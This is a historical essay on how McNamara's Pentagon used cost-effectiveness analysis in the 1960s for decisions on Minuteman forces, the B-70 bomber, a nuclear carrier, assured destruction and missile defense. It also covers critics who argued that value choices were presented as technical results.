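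McNamara's last choice was how large a force to buy. The services' proposals would cost about $10 billion more over five years than his program of $31 billion. He judged that the extra forces would bring "strongly diminishing returns" and add very little target destruction. The table gives some of his figures for 1967, with his force first and the services' second. "Soft" sites had no special protection, and intermediate-range missiles threatened mainly America's allies.

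| Percentage destroyed | Optimistic | Median | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban industrial floor space | 84 / 84 | 79 / 79 | 68 / 68 |
| Bomber bases | 98 / 99 | 94 / 99 | 81 / 99 |
| Backup airfields for bombers | 99 / 99 | 72 / 96 | 7 / 78 |
| Soft intermediate-range missile sites | 99 / 99 | 85 / 92 | 2 / 96 |
| Soft intercontinental missile sites | 99 / 99 | 82 / 97 | 43 / 97 |
| Hard intercontinental missile sites | 54 / 77 | 7 / 25 | 1 / 5 |

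McNamara's conclusion fits the damage to cities, which is the same for both forces in every case, but it fits the damage to military targets less well. Applied to his target list, the percentages imply that the extra $10 billion would let the United States destroy about 115 more military targets in the optimistic case and about 420 more in the pessimistic one. He thought the pessimistic case improbable, and he planned to expand Minuteman production capacity in case the Soviet Union built more missiles than expected. Those are reasonable grounds for refusing the money, but they depend on how likely he thought the pessimistic case was and how much he valued military targets compared with cities, neither of which the calculations could determine.

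General Curtis LeMay, the Air Force chief of staff, complained in *Memorandum from Gen. LeMay to SAFS, September 18* (1961) that McNamara rejected minimum deterrence in the August draft but recommended forces that largely contradicted this. LeMay had a point in the pessimistic case, where McNamara's force would still destroy most of the bomber bases and two-thirds of the urban floor space, but almost none of the hard missile sites or the missiles aimed at allies.

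Within the program, McNamara often compared weapons at equal cost. A wing of B-52s with its tankers and missiles would cost about $1.4 billion over five years. The same money would buy 250 Minutemen or six Polaris submarines carrying 96 missiles in total. He recommended buying no more B-52s. A Polaris missile cost about 2.6 times as much as a Minuteman by this comparison, but he still asked for six submarines because they could hide at sea and hold their fire until late in a war.

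Taylor told Kennedy in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13* that the services thought the program too small, a number of Kennedy's staff thought it too big, and the President had to decide. In March 1962, McNamara (1962) gave a congressional committee revised plans that replaced the 900 fixed and 100 mobile Minutemen he had proposed for 1967 with 1,100 fixed ones.

### The B-70 bomber

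In March 1961 McNamara asked the Air Force to compare its proposed B-70 bomber, which would fly at about 2,000 miles an hour and 70,000 feet, with the alternatives. The Department of the Air Force's *Project No. 13 (Comparison of Proposed B-70 Force With Alternatives)* (1961) objected to judging each weapon in isolation. Missiles could destroy air defenses and so help bombers get through, so the Air Force wanted to rank whole forces of equal cost by what their weapons achieved together. This was a sound way to avoid the error of estimating each weapon's kills separately and adding them up when the weapons interact.

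The Air Force started with the weapons it already expected to have in 1969 and added $8 billion, enough for 180 B-70s, 180 B-52s or 1,850 Minutemen. The force with B-70s destroyed at least as many targets as any other, but the force with extra Minutemen did nearly as well. The Air Force then added a secondary criterion, the number of bombers that survived the attack and could keep fighting. This put the B-70 force clearly ahead, with 93 surviving bombers compared with 75 for the B-52 force and 53 for the Minuteman force.

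The secondary criterion could hardly have favored missiles, because the study assumed that every surviving land-based missile would be fired at once. Only bombers could remain, and the Minuteman option added none. The analysts left Polaris out of the calculation, although they acknowledged that it might be most useful as a reserve.

The ranking also depended on the targets. In a simpler comparison of equal-cost forces, each made up of one type of weapon, B-70s destroyed the most targets built to withstand a blast pressure of 100 pounds per square inch, while Minutemen did best against targets that could withstand only 10 pounds. The B-70's cost was also disputed. The Pentagon's Weapon Systems Evaluation Group used a higher estimate and found the B-70 unattractive except against very hard targets, but with the Air Force's estimate it was competitive against all the targets.

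By 1962 the Air Force had turned the B-70 into the RS-70, a "reconnaissance-strike" aircraft that would look for targets after the first missiles had landed and attack whatever remained. McNamara's criterion was to meet the country's needs at the lowest overall cost. He compared the force already planned for 1967 with three larger or improved versions. One of these put a transmitter in each missile, without adding any aircraft or missiles, to report whether it was on course when its engine stopped, so that commanders could send another if it was not.

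| Force in 1967 | Hard missile sites destroyed | Additional military targets destroyed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned force | 36% | – | – |
| With four wings of B-70s | 47% | about 24 | more than $10 billion |
| With three wings of RS-70s | 96% | about 95 | $10 billion |
| With missile transmitters | 95% | about 86 | a small fraction of the RS-70's |

The target totals come from applying McNamara's percentages to his list of 1,160 military targets. The RS-70 force destroys slightly more targets than the force with transmitters, so it would rank first if cost were ignored, but the force with transmitters ranks well ahead when cost is included.

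McNamara acknowledged assuming that the United States would already know where nearly all the targets were, apart from mobile ones. This assumption did much to produce the result. The Air Force wanted the RS-70 largely to find mobile or poorly located targets, but McNamara's criterion did not count this ability. If the objective is to find and destroy such targets, the RS-70 ranks above missiles aimed in advance, provided that its radar works.

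McNamara doubted that the radar could recognize a mobile missile. It would have to scan 100,000 square miles an hour, or about 300,000 blocks of ground a second, each 50 feet on a side, and his experts thought even that much detail was far from enough. So the ranking changed only for someone who accepted both the Air Force's criterion and its technical forecast. McNamara was less strict with his own alternative. Its transmitters were also still in development, but the table was based on the assumption that they would work.

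Both options may have looked better than they were. McNamara warned that Soviet missiles might be gone before American weapons reached their sites. Destroying an empty silo would protect nobody, but it would still be included in the percentage of sites destroyed.

General Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, had argued for the B-70 by another criterion, the expense it would force on the enemy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he testified that defending against the B-70 would cost the Soviet Union about four times what the bomber cost the United States. The Air Force's 1969 calculations show a small effect of this kind. If the United States buys the B-70, the Soviet Union spends more on fighters and antiaircraft missiles to stop it and builds 2,000 intercontinental missiles, compared with 2,150 if the United States buys Minutemen. McNamara's table did not count this effect,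 although it would exist only if Soviet leaders responded as the Air Force expected.

All the Chiefs except the Air Force's supported McNamara. He funded three prototypes, at $1.3 billion, and work on the radar, but the aircraft never went into production. The question of a new bomber soon came up again. McNamara's nuclear forces memorandum for fiscal 1966–1970, published by the National Security Archive, listed it among the six major issues and estimated that 200 aircraft would cost $8.9 to $11.5 billion over five years.

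### Nuclear power for an aircraft carrier

The Navy's dispute with McNamara concerned the carrier later named *John F. Kennedy*. Congress had authorized it with oil-fired engines, but Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor program, and most of the Navy's leaders wanted nuclear power. A nuclear ship could steam at high speed almost without limit and depended less on tankers. According to *A3W*, GlobalSecurity.org's history of the reactor proposed for the ship, the nuclear version could also carry 50 per cent more aviation fuel and ammunition.

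McNamara accepted that nuclear-powered ships were better if cost did not matter. In a memorandum of 20 April 1963, he explained that cost had to matter because it measured what the country gave up elsewhere. The Navy's wider plan to use nuclear power in all major warships of 8,000 tons or more would add more than $600 million to shipbuilding costs over five years. McNamara asked how the plan would change the number of carriers, escorts and supply ships the Navy needed.

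The Navy replied in September that five nuclear carrier groups could do the work of six conventional ones. Whether that would save money depends on which costs one counts. If a nuclear carrier costs *k* times as much as a conventional one, five nuclear carriers are cheaper than six conventional ones when

5*k* < 6, or *k* < 1.2.

McNamara put the construction cost at $440 million for a nuclear carrier and $280 million for a conventional one, a difference of about 57 per cent. Five nuclear carriers would cost $2.2 billion to build and six conventional ones $1.68 billion. The Navy counted the cost of the ship and its aircraft over 25 to 30 years and found that a nuclear carrier cost only 3 per cent more. On that basis, five nuclear carriers cost about 14 per cent less than six conventional ones. The two sides could have agreed that five nuclear carriers equaled six conventional ones and still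 have disagreed about which group cost less.

In principle the Navy was right to count costs over the ship's whole life, since the choice of engine affects fuel and maintenance as well as construction. A speaker quoted in the Congressional Record (1965) made the same case, listing development, outfitting, repairs and refueling among the costs to include. But the 3 per cent figure could mislead. The aircraft cost a lot, and about the same for either ship, so including them shrinks the percentage difference while leaving the dollar difference unchanged. Counting the aircraft makes sense if the Navy will give up a carrier and its air wing to pay for nuclear power. If it will keep the same number of carriers, the relevant figure is the extra cost of each ship.

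McNamara was deciding about one ship, and he was not convinced that nuclear power offered a net advantage. On 9 October he told the Navy to go ahead with an oil-fired ship. His public reason was to avoid further delay (U.S. Naval Institute 1994), and he said the decision did not prejudge the future of nuclear power.

At hearings that November, a senator asked whether McNamara meant that a farm truck that gets the grain to town at 30 miles an hour is as good as one that can do 80. McNamara thought it an excellent analogy. The grain gets to town either way, so the farmer should spend the difference on something else. This is a criterion of least cost for a fixed objective, and it favors the conventional ship if both ships meet the objective. The Navy wanted the most capable ship it could get, a criterion that ranks the nuclear carrier first. Rickover later objected to the method itself. He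 argued that a larger number of conventional escorts and a smaller number of nuclear ones provided different capabilities, and that equal cost did not make them comparable.

More analysis helped the Navy's case. Later in the decade McNamara's own systems analysts estimated that a nuclear escort would cost about 1.2 times as much as a conventional one over its life, and judged four nuclear escorts better than five conventional ones, which would cost about the same. McNamara also approved three nuclear carriers in the mid-1960s, when the Vietnam War had increased the need for modern carriers. Congress was still unsure in the 1990s, when it directed its audit office, the GAO, to study the cost-effectiveness of nuclear carriers.

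### What the Army told its reviewers to check

Once budget decisions depended on studies, the services needed officers who could find the faults in them. Heymont, Bryk and Linstone (1965), in *Guide for Reviewers of Studies Containing Cost-Effectiveness Analysis*, gave the Army more than seventy questions to ask. They worked at the Research Analysis Corporation, which did research for the Army. They repeated RAND's advice to fix either cost or effectiveness and to distrust ratios, and they used Weaver's old goal of maximum "military worth" as an example of a criterion too general to mean anything.

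Under the guide, reviewers were to begin with the problem itself. An analyst may ask which rifle to buy when the squad needs enough firepower to do certain jobs, and a rifle is only one way to provide it. By this test, finding mobile missiles might be a need, but "a manned bomber" was not.

Reviewers should next ask whether the measure of effectiveness covers all the important objectives. One study had judged air defenses by how well they protected railway bridges, the weakest points in a supply line, and ignored the danger of leaving everything else exposed. Heymont and colleagues suggested imagining an absurd weapon that does only one job. If it scores well, the measure is too narrow. The Air Force's count of surviving bombers fails this test, because a bomber that never left its base would get a perfect score.

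They also warned against judging systems by average performance when the objective is to ensure a minimum. One air defense system might reliably shoot down 25 to 35 of every 100 attacking bombers, while another might shoot down far more in one raid and none in the next. The erratic system could be better for wearing down an enemy air force over many raids, but it would be unacceptable for protecting a city from a single nuclear attack.

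Some qualities could not sensibly be expressed as numbers. One study had added up army divisions' scores for firepower, mobility, intelligence and three other factors. The guide's preferred method was to rank the divisions on each factor separately. Reviewers could then reject a division if another of equal cost ranked at least as high on every factor and higher on at least one, without deciding how much firepower mobility was worth. If one division was more mobile but another had better intelligence, the rankings could not determine which was better, and an officer had to judge.

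In the guide, Heymont and colleagues also told reviewers to check that the criterion served higher-level objectives. An army could make a division more mobile by taking away its guns, and the division would then rank higher in a study that compared divisions only by mobility. Heymont and colleagues advised officers to look for the higher-level objectives in the Army's planning documents. This could help reviewers catch a study that ignored the Army's aims, but it was little use when the services disagreed about the aims themselves, as they did over the B-70.

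Another question was whether a study's recommendations happened to benefit the agency that had prepared it. Bias might show in the alternatives the study left out or the effectiveness measures it chose. As an example of biased wording, the guide described an Army study that called all the Air Force's fixed-wing airplanes "long take off and landing" aircraft, and it warned that such language could hurt the Army's case when other agencies read the study. The guide therefore gave advice on winning arguments in the Pentagon as well as on honest analysis.

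### Advising and deciding

Many officers accepted analysis but objected to the analysts' new position in the hierarchy. Admiral George Anderson, who had been chief of naval operations when the Navy asked for nuclear ships, told the National Press Club in September 1963 that analysts were working "above the professional military level rather than in an advisory capacity". He thought specialists were drawing conclusions outside their own fields before they had all the evidence. White complained of a "tree-full-of-owls type of so-called professional 'defense intellectuals'".

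Air & Space Forces Magazine printed Anderson's complaint at the head of its October 1963 article on cost-effectiveness, subtitled "Tool or Club?" The Air Force had pioneered systems analysis to help its own officers. Now a service had to send the Secretary several alternatives, perhaps four or five, and someone who would never use the weapon made the choice. The service often got a system that was not its first choice. The article argued that the Secretary's staff tended to assume that any of the alternatives would meet the need, and so gave too little weight to a mixture of weapons.

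Rickover made a similar complaint to a Senate subcommittee, saying that the Pentagon had asked the Navy one question after another about the future of nuclear power, then decided against it to avoid delay. He asked whether the Navy had to analyze its whole future before it could put a reactor in one ship. His complaint suggests that incomplete studies favored McNamara's side. Congress had already authorized an oil-fired carrier, so the burden of proof was on the Navy.

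Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, another of McNamara's analysts, answered the officers in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). As Hodgson summarizes their argument, every analysis depends on assumptions that anyone can challenge, so nobody should accept an analysis as universally correct. For that reason, they preferred analysis to claims of experience, which an outsider cannot check. They also maintained that the Secretary made the decisions and that analysis only helped him.

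The carrier dispute supports their account of who made the decisions. *A3W* reports that Hitch and Harold Brown, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, both favored nuclear power, and McNamara overruled them. He also changed his plans for the B-47s after listening to the Chiefs. Their defense that the assumptions were open is weaker, because few people could see them. McNamara's tables on the B-70 were secret, and he showed them to Congress off the record. The Chiefs did see the drafts, but according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, they objected in November 1962 that a draft memorandum had quoted an Air Force study and left out part of the passage.

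Anderson's objection is also stronger if deciding includes choosing the measures. The Secretary's office gave the services a standard format for their proposals. For strategic forces, they had to estimate how many targets they would destroy in each of six categories. For tactical air forces, they had to report tons of bombs delivered, hours on station and sorties flown. A general who thought none of these measures reflected his aircraft's purpose could say so in his comments, but he still had to fill in the table, and the Secretary would use those figures to compare his aircraft with the alternatives.

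## How much nuclear force is enough: assured destruction and damage limiting, 1963–1968

In 1961 McNamara judged nuclear forces by the percentage of each kind of Soviet target they would destroy after a Soviet attack. By 1963 he relied mainly on a simpler test, assured destruction, which he measured by the shares of the Soviet population and industry that the surviving force could destroy. Forces beyond that had to be justified by damage limiting, which meant reducing death and destruction in the United States if deterrence failed.

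### The threshold

McNamara changed his figures for assured destruction almost every year. In November 1963 he wanted to be able to destroy 150 Soviet cities, 30 per cent of the population (68 million people), half of industry, and the government and its military controls. The next month Kermit Gordon, the budget director, quoted this objective in *Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson*. In December 1964, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1966-1970 Programs for Strategic Offensive Forces*, McNamara lowered the population figure to 25 per cent (55 million), raised the industry figure to more than two-thirds, and no longer listed the government. A year later, in the Department of Defense's *Recommended FY 1967-71 Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1965), he wrote that nobody could state the required destruction precisely, or needed to. To estimate costs, he used a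 force able to deliver the equivalent of 400 one-megaton warheads on Soviet cities. In 1971 Enthoven and Smith recalled the standard as 20 to 25 per cent of the population and half of industry. The Office of the Historian quotes them as calling it a "judgment".

The damage estimates also changed. In 1964 McNamara expected 400 warheads to kill 28 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 74 per cent of industry. In his 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence*, he put the results at over a third of the population and half of industry. Much of the fall in the industrial figure probably came from a new index. The old one included a separate measure of war industries, which were concentrated in a few places, so a few warheads seemed to destroy a great deal. In 1965 analysts switched to gross industrial product alone. Soviet factories had not become harder to hit, but by the new measure the same 400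 warheads could no longer destroy two-thirds of industry.

The first threshold also fitted the planned force suspiciously well. In August 1963 McNamara's staff calculated that 1,200 Minutemen, with the other strategic forces, would kill 30 per cent of the population and destroy 51 per cent of industry under pessimistic assumptions. With 950 Minutemen the figures were 25 and 45 per cent. Three months later the threshold was 30 and 50 per cent, which only the larger force met.

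A White House comment on the August draft, published by the Office of the Historian, raised this kind of doubt before the threshold appeared. It was probably written by the presidential adviser Carl Kaysen, since *Memorandum from Maj. Smith to Bundy* mentions that he had commented on the draft and thought 950 missiles could do almost the same job. The commentator noted that McNamara had justified the force in 1961 by attacks on Soviet weapons, in 1962 by damage limiting and in 1963 by assured destruction. The planned total of ballistic missiles had changed little, from 1,987 to 2,163 to 1,972. He suggested that these were perhaps the smallest numbers the services would accept, and he expected Enthoven to answer him by changing "the rationale of the DOD figures without changing the figures". This does not prove that the staff started with 1,200 missiles and then looked for a justification,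 but they had not derived the number from a theory of deterrence.

By November new calculations had made the line less clear. Even under pessimistic assumptions, 950 Minutemen would help to kill 29 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. Under expected conditions, the United States could meet the objective with no Minutemen. Gordon used these results to argue for building the missiles more slowly.

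The case for 1,200 missiles therefore depended on how much to spend on protection against bad luck. The White House commentator counted six pessimistic assumptions. If each was as likely as the expected outcome, the chance of all six together was (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. That calculation treats the six as independent, but a Soviet government that built missile defenses might also build more missiles, which would make the combination more likely. The threshold could not settle how much to spend on protection against that combination. *Memorandum from Keeny to Bundy* (Keeny, 1963) records that McNamara refused the budget office's cuts and agreed to put the question to the President, but by 1965 the planned force was down to 1,000.

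### What each block of warheads added

The argument that more warheads would add little rests on a calculation in the memorandum of December 1964. The table assumes that one-megaton warheads reach Soviet cities chosen to maximize deaths, in a population of 240 million with few fallout shelters. The last two columns give the gain per 100 warheads from each added block.

| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Added deaths per 100 warheads (millions) | Added industry per 100 warheads (percentage points) |
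|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 11% | 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 200 | 46 | 19% | 65% | 21 | 15 |
| 400 | 68 | 28% | 74% | 11 | 4.5 |
| 800 | 94 | 39% | 77% | 6.5 | 0.75 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 45% | 79% | 3.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,600 | 118 | 49% | 80% | 2.3 | 0.25 |

The gains from adding warheads shrink because the largest cities are targeted first. The ten largest held 8 per cent of the Soviet Union's population and a quarter of its industry. After about 850 warheads, the remaining targets were towns of fewer than 20,000 people.

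Industrial damage levels off sooner than deaths, however. Beyond 400 warheads, additional warheads destroy almost no more industry, but going from 400 to 800 adds 26 million deaths, slightly more than the first 100 warheads cause. The extra force therefore looks nearly useless when measured by industrial damage, but only less efficient when measured by deaths.

The thresholds also imply very different forces. By interpolation from the table, it takes 400 warheads to kill the 68 million people in the 1963 objective, but only 100 to destroy half of industry. For the 1964 objective, it takes about 280 warheads to kill 55 million people and about 240 to destroy two-thirds of industry. If the Soviet Union gave its whole population fallout shelters, McNamara's staff expected 400 warheads to kill 51 million people instead of 68 million. Killing 55 million would then take about 470 warheads, although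 the factories would be as vulnerable as before.

### What damage deters

Where the curve flattens, another warhead adds little to the damage being measured, but the curve doesn't show how much damage will deter an attack. Suppose one hostile leader would call off an attack if he expected to lose 10 per cent of his population, and another only if he expected to lose 35 per cent. On the 1964 figures, about 100 delivered warheads would deter the first and about 650 the second. Although the curve is the same in both cases, a force that delivers 400 is four times as large as needed to deter the first leader and too small to deter the second.

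McNamara admitted in 1964 that nobody could say precisely how much destruction was enough. He thought it reasonable to assume that any industrialized nation would find it intolerable to lose a quarter of its people and two-thirds of its industry. This may well have been right, but it was an assumption about nations in general and gave no evidence of what Soviet leaders feared.

Brookings' *How Much Was Enough* lists estimates from other officials, including Admiral Arleigh Burke's that 232 warheads would destroy the Soviet Union and General Taylor's that "a few hundred" missiles would deter it. According to the 1964 table, 232 warheads would kill about 50 million people. The National Institute for Public Policy (2009) quotes a later argument that 10 to 100 surviving warheads should be more than enough to deter any rational leader. People who accept the same table can still disagree by a factor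 of forty about how many warheads are enough, even though, as the institute observes, damage totals seem to let analysts answer a very hard question with mathematical precision.

It was also unclear whether deaths and factories were the right things to count. The 1963 objective had included the Soviet government and military controls, and leaders who cared most about staying in power might have feared losing these more than losing their towns. The economist McGuire (1967), in *The Structure of Choice Between Deterrence and Defense*, accepted that there was "legitimate disagreement" over how to measure damage. He thought the difficulty of estimating how a country weighed damage to itself against damage to its enemy was "virtually insurmountable", and greater still when the country was an adversary. In July 1969 the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 64* (1969)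 passed on President Nixon's request for measures of a war's outcome beyond surviving population and industry. Nixon also wanted to know how well American forces could deter an attack that was less than all-out. The ability to kill 55 million people might not deter a small attack, because an enemy might not believe that the United States would respond to it by killing so many.

General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, urged McNamara in *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* to keep a "substantially greater" capability for assured destruction than the Soviet Union had. Under McNamara's fixed threshold, new Soviet missiles mattered only if they reduced what American forces could do after an attack. Wheeler's standard was relative, so any increase in the damage the Soviet Union could do might call for more American weapons. The two countries could not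 both meet such a standard, though both could meet a fixed one.

### Kent's study of damage limiting

Once the country could meet the threshold, McNamara had to decide how much to spend on saving American lives. Glenn Kent, an Air Force brigadier general working for Harold Brown, led the main study, the Defense Department's *A Summary Study of Strategic Offensive and Defensive Forces* (1964). His team asked what share of Americans would survive if the Soviet Union spent a given sum on attacking them and the United States spent a given sum on protecting them.

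There were several ways to save lives. The country could build fallout shelters, shoot down missiles or bombers, hunt submarines, or destroy Soviet weapons before they took off. Kent's team compared them by the cost of offsetting another thousand pounds of Soviet missile payload. They moved money among the programs until another dollar brought the same return in each. Kent (2008), in *Thinking About America's Defense*, gives the result for keeping 70 per cent of Americans alive against Soviet forces costing $37 billion:

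| Program | Cost ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Fallout shelters | 5.2 |
| Missile defense | 12.8 |
| Offensive missiles aimed at Soviet weapons | about 6 |
| Antisubmarine forces | about 1 |
| Bomber defense | about 3 |
| Total | 28 |

Fallout shelters were the best bargain and would save 20 to 30 per cent of the population in a wide range of attacks. Blast shelters in the big cities did less well, partly because of the choice of measure. At higher levels of spending, they could save as many lives per dollar as missile defense, or more, if enough people reached them. But Kent dropped them because they protected only people, while missile defense also protected factories. The civil defense analysts who had studied blast shelters never accepted this.

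Kent's team then calculated a cost-exchange ratio, which divided American spending on limiting damage by Soviet spending on causing it. A ratio above one meant that the Soviet Union could cancel American protection for less than the protection cost. The published ratio was 0.4 for 50 per cent survival, 0.8 for 70 per cent and 1.4 for 85 per cent. The team concluded that the United States could keep a significant ability to limit damage at reasonable cost.

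In 2008 Kent recalled a much gloomier result. He wrote that creating damage was always cheaper at the margin than limiting it, and that the briefing for McNamara used revised ratios of about 2 for 70 per cent survival and probably 6 for 90 per cent. He said the published figures had relied on the official exchange rate, which made Soviet weapons look too expensive. This does not fit the Department of Defense study, in which his team reported pricing Soviet weapons as if American manufacturers had built them.

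The published figures were still optimistic for the United States. They rested on the assumption that the Soviet Union would divide its money among missiles, submarines and bombers. The team noted that a Soviet force made up only of land-based missiles could impose the same American costs for $25 billion instead of $37 billion, which raises the ratio of American to Soviet costs for 70 per cent survival from about 0.8 to 1.1. In the main case, the team also assumed that American missiles would hit Soviet missiles still in their silos. If the Soviet Union struck first and fired everything at cities, some 29 million fewer Americans would survive, about 14 per cent of the population.

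### Lives saved or costs exchanged

Whether damage limiting was worth buying depended on the criterion. The simplest was the number of American lives it would save in a war. In December 1964 McNamara's staff estimated that 163 million of 210 million Americans would die if the country spent nothing more on limiting damage. Fallout shelters costing $5.2 billion would reduce this to 120 million, at about $120 for each life saved. Another $5 billion, mostly for offensive missiles and bomber defense, would save only 2 million more people if the Soviet Union attacked cities immediately, but 38 million if it attacked them after American missiles had struck Soviet forces.

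McNamara gave more weight to how the Soviet Union would respond. In 1964 he pointed out that American damage limiting would undermine the Soviet Union's own capacity for assured destruction. If Soviet leaders wanted to preserve that capacity, they would build more missiles to overcome American defenses. Kent recalled McNamara saying that the United States would probably lose such a race and should avoid it. McNamara also expected critics to point out that 70 per cent survival still meant some 60 million dead.

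The Department of Defense figures for 1965 show how much a Soviet response could change the result. In a Soviet first strike in 1975, 130 to 135 million Americans would die under the approved program. Adding a $35.7 billion program with missile defenses for 47 cities would reduce deaths to 50 to 80 million. If the Soviet Union responded with a much larger force, deaths would rise to 75 to 100 million, and the United States would also have to spend more on its own offensive forces. That would still be 30 to 60 million fewer deaths than under the approved program, at an additional cost of about $43 billion.

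The defenses were therefore still worth something by the criterion of lives saved in a war, even after the Soviet response. But they would reduce deaths in a war by only about a third, so an arms race that made war 50 percent more likely would cancel the gain. No one could reliably estimate the race's effect on the likelihood of war. The cost-exchange ratio leaves out that effect, as well as how hard each economy would find it to pay. It compares what each side would have to spend to continue the race, which matters most if one already believes that the Soviet Union will match every American defense.

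Kent credited his study with persuading McNamara to seek a treaty limiting missile defenses instead. The change in objectives was slower than Kent remembered. He recalled that damage limiting disappeared from the objectives in the 1964 memorandum, but the declassified text still lists it as one of two. In 1965 McNamara refused to deploy the Army's Nike-X missile defense, at $12.7 billion over five years, but kept funding its development. The next year, in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, he rejected any attempt to keep American deaths very low regardless of how the Soviet Union responded, a goal he thought was probably impossible.

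A light defense against China was easier to justify by the same reasoning, because China was years away from having missiles that could reach the United States, and it could not easily overwhelm a defense. McNamara announced one in September 1967. It had political problems that were not reflected in estimates of deaths or cost ratios. The Office of the Historian notes that officials thought defending only 25 cities could not be justified politically, and that both supporters and opponents of missile defense would attack a light system. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting missile defenses in 1972.

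### A yardstick or a war plan

McNamara's analysts could argue that the assured-destruction threshold was a standard for limiting what the services asked for and had no bearing on how the country would fight. The record supports much of this argument. In 1964 McNamara wrote that firing the whole force at cities would be a poor use of it, because some weapons could reduce damage to the United States by destroying Soviet forces.

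The officers who wrote the war plan in Omaha used other criteria. In the mid-1960s they assigned 200 warheads to 40 suspected missile-defense sites near Tallinn, five to a site, because they wanted about a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one. McNamara's analysts called this "ridiculous". Kent tested the allocation by calculating how many of 1,000 warheads would reach other targets. If the sites were as dangerous as feared, 520 would get through with no attack on the sites, 696 with four warheads assigned to each site, and 694 with five. The planners' five per site was nearly the best number by this measure, though Kent did not try to defend the criterion they had used to choose it. His result depended on the sites being missile defenses, which McNamara's 1965 memorandum had treated as doubtful.

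The threshold had some effect on budgets. For fiscal 1967 to 1971, the services proposed strategic programs costing $50.5 billion, and McNamara recommended $27.3 billion. Assured destruction helped him refuse a new bomber, since missiles could already inflict the required damage. But more than half of the difference was for Nike-X, which he refused mainly because the Soviet Union could offset it.

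McNamara used the threshold as a budget device, but he also told the President that this level of destruction should deter a Soviet attack, so its value depended on whether he was right about Soviet leaders. He did not reduce the force to fit the threshold. In December 1964 he calculated that the authorized missiles alone could kill 105 million people after a Soviet first strike. By his own table, that meant delivering about 1,100 warheads, roughly four times as many as his threshold of 55 million deaths required. He had reasons for a margin, including the chance of better Soviet defenses and the wish to keep some missiles for military targets, but its size was a separate judgment that could not be derived from the threshold.

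## Critics who said value choices were presented as technical results, 1961–1975

Critics of McNamara's analysts, many of them scientists and academics, thought the analysts were presenting moral and political choices as the results of calculation. Some were saying so by 1961. More joined them after August 1965, when President Johnson announced that the whole government would adopt PPBS, because the method then began to affect dams, forests and foreign aid as well as missiles. The military officers who complained mostly objected to the analysts' place in the Pentagon.

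These critics often did not separate three claims that need different evidence. They said that some studies hid value choices, that no study of a large question could avoid such choices, and that the form of the method gave some values more weight than others. Two British scientists who had helped create operations research made a separate complaint about data.

### Analysis without experience

The physicist Patrick Blackett directed the British Admiralty's operations research during the war, and his group made the case for larger convoys. In an April 1961 essay in the magazine *Encounter*, he argued that the new American writers on nuclear strategy had abandoned the checks against results of real operations that made such work reliable. He also considered game theory a poor guide to real operations.

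Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who became chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence, argued more generally that the less an analysis is "founded on experience", the less precise its conclusions will be, "however sophisticated and glamorous the mathematics" (quoted in Perry, *The Air Force and Operations Research*, 1969).

Blackett and Zuckerman had seen in 1942 how data could test a proximate criterion. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, proposed bombing the houses of German workers and measured the likely effect by the number of people made homeless, as a proxy for damage to morale. Blackett thought Cherwell had overestimated the destruction about sixfold. A study of the German raids on Hull and Birmingham, which Zuckerman had helped conduct, found no breakdown of morale in either city. The government went ahead with the bombing anyway, so good data did not stop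 officials from using a poor criterion.

Wohlstetter replied to the scientists in 1963 that eminent men who gave opinions on nuclear strategy had no better evidence than the analysts they criticized. Blackett, for example, thought the nuclear balance was fairly stable because even a few surviving weapons would deter an attacker, but no wartime record could show how many would be enough.

Perry, who worked at RAND, described what happened when analysts did stay close to their data. After the war, the operations research staff at Air Force headquarters kept to questions they could easily quantify and avoided arguments about doctrine. The Air Force's first important result from operations research, in 1944, was better bombing by B-17s and B-24s, and its most recent, when Perry spoke in 1969, was advice on better bombing by B-52s over Vietnam. RAND, and later separate systems analysis staffs,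 took up the choice of weapons and strategy. RAND gained from this division of labor, so Perry was not a neutral witness, but his account does show a drawback of Zuckerman's caution, which is that if analysts leave the large questions alone, somebody else has to answer them with no more data.

Studies of research and development have the least experience to draw on, because the weapon does not yet exist. Knorr (1966), in *On the Cost-effectiveness Approach to Military R&D*, a critique that RAND itself published, warned that exaggerating the approach's usefulness was particularly dangerous in this area. Hitch's evidence on early cost estimates suggests why. If the estimated costs of two proposed missiles can each be wrong by a factor of two or more, a study that finds one 30 per cent cheaper is very weak evidence that it will be. Knorr wanted empirical studies of when cost-effectiveness guidance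 had helped policymakers and when it had misled them. Such studies would have been the closest substitute for the battle results that Blackett found missing.

Blackett and Zuckerman were right about how much confidence such studies deserved. But their argument does not support the broader charge that value choices were presented as technical results, because a study can have far too little data without favoring anyone's values.

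### Whose losses count

Anatol Rapoport, a mathematician who worked on game theory, accepted the mathematics but objected to how strategists used it. In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), he argued that strategic calculation begins only after someone has assigned values to the outcomes, and that strategists tended to treat those values as settled even though choosing them was the moral question.

A standard game theory example shows how much can depend on them. Two countries each decide whether to arm. The figures in the table are invented. The first number is the outcome's value to the country choosing, and the second is its value to the other country.

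| | Other country disarms | Other country arms |
|---|---|---|
| Disarm | 5 / 5 | −10 / 10 |
| Arm | 10 / −10 | −5 / −5 |

A country that counts only its own results should arm whatever the other does, since arming yields 10 rather than 5 if the other disarms, and −5 rather than −10 if the other arms. Both countries therefore arm and end up at −5, although both would have preferred mutual disarmament. If each instead gives the other's result a weight *w* compared with its own, disarming is worth 5 + 5*w* and arming is worth 10 − 10*w* when the other disarms. When the other arms, the values are −10 + 10*w* and −5 − 5*w*. In both cases disarming is better if *w* is more than one-third, so the recommendation can reverse without any change in the facts about weapons.

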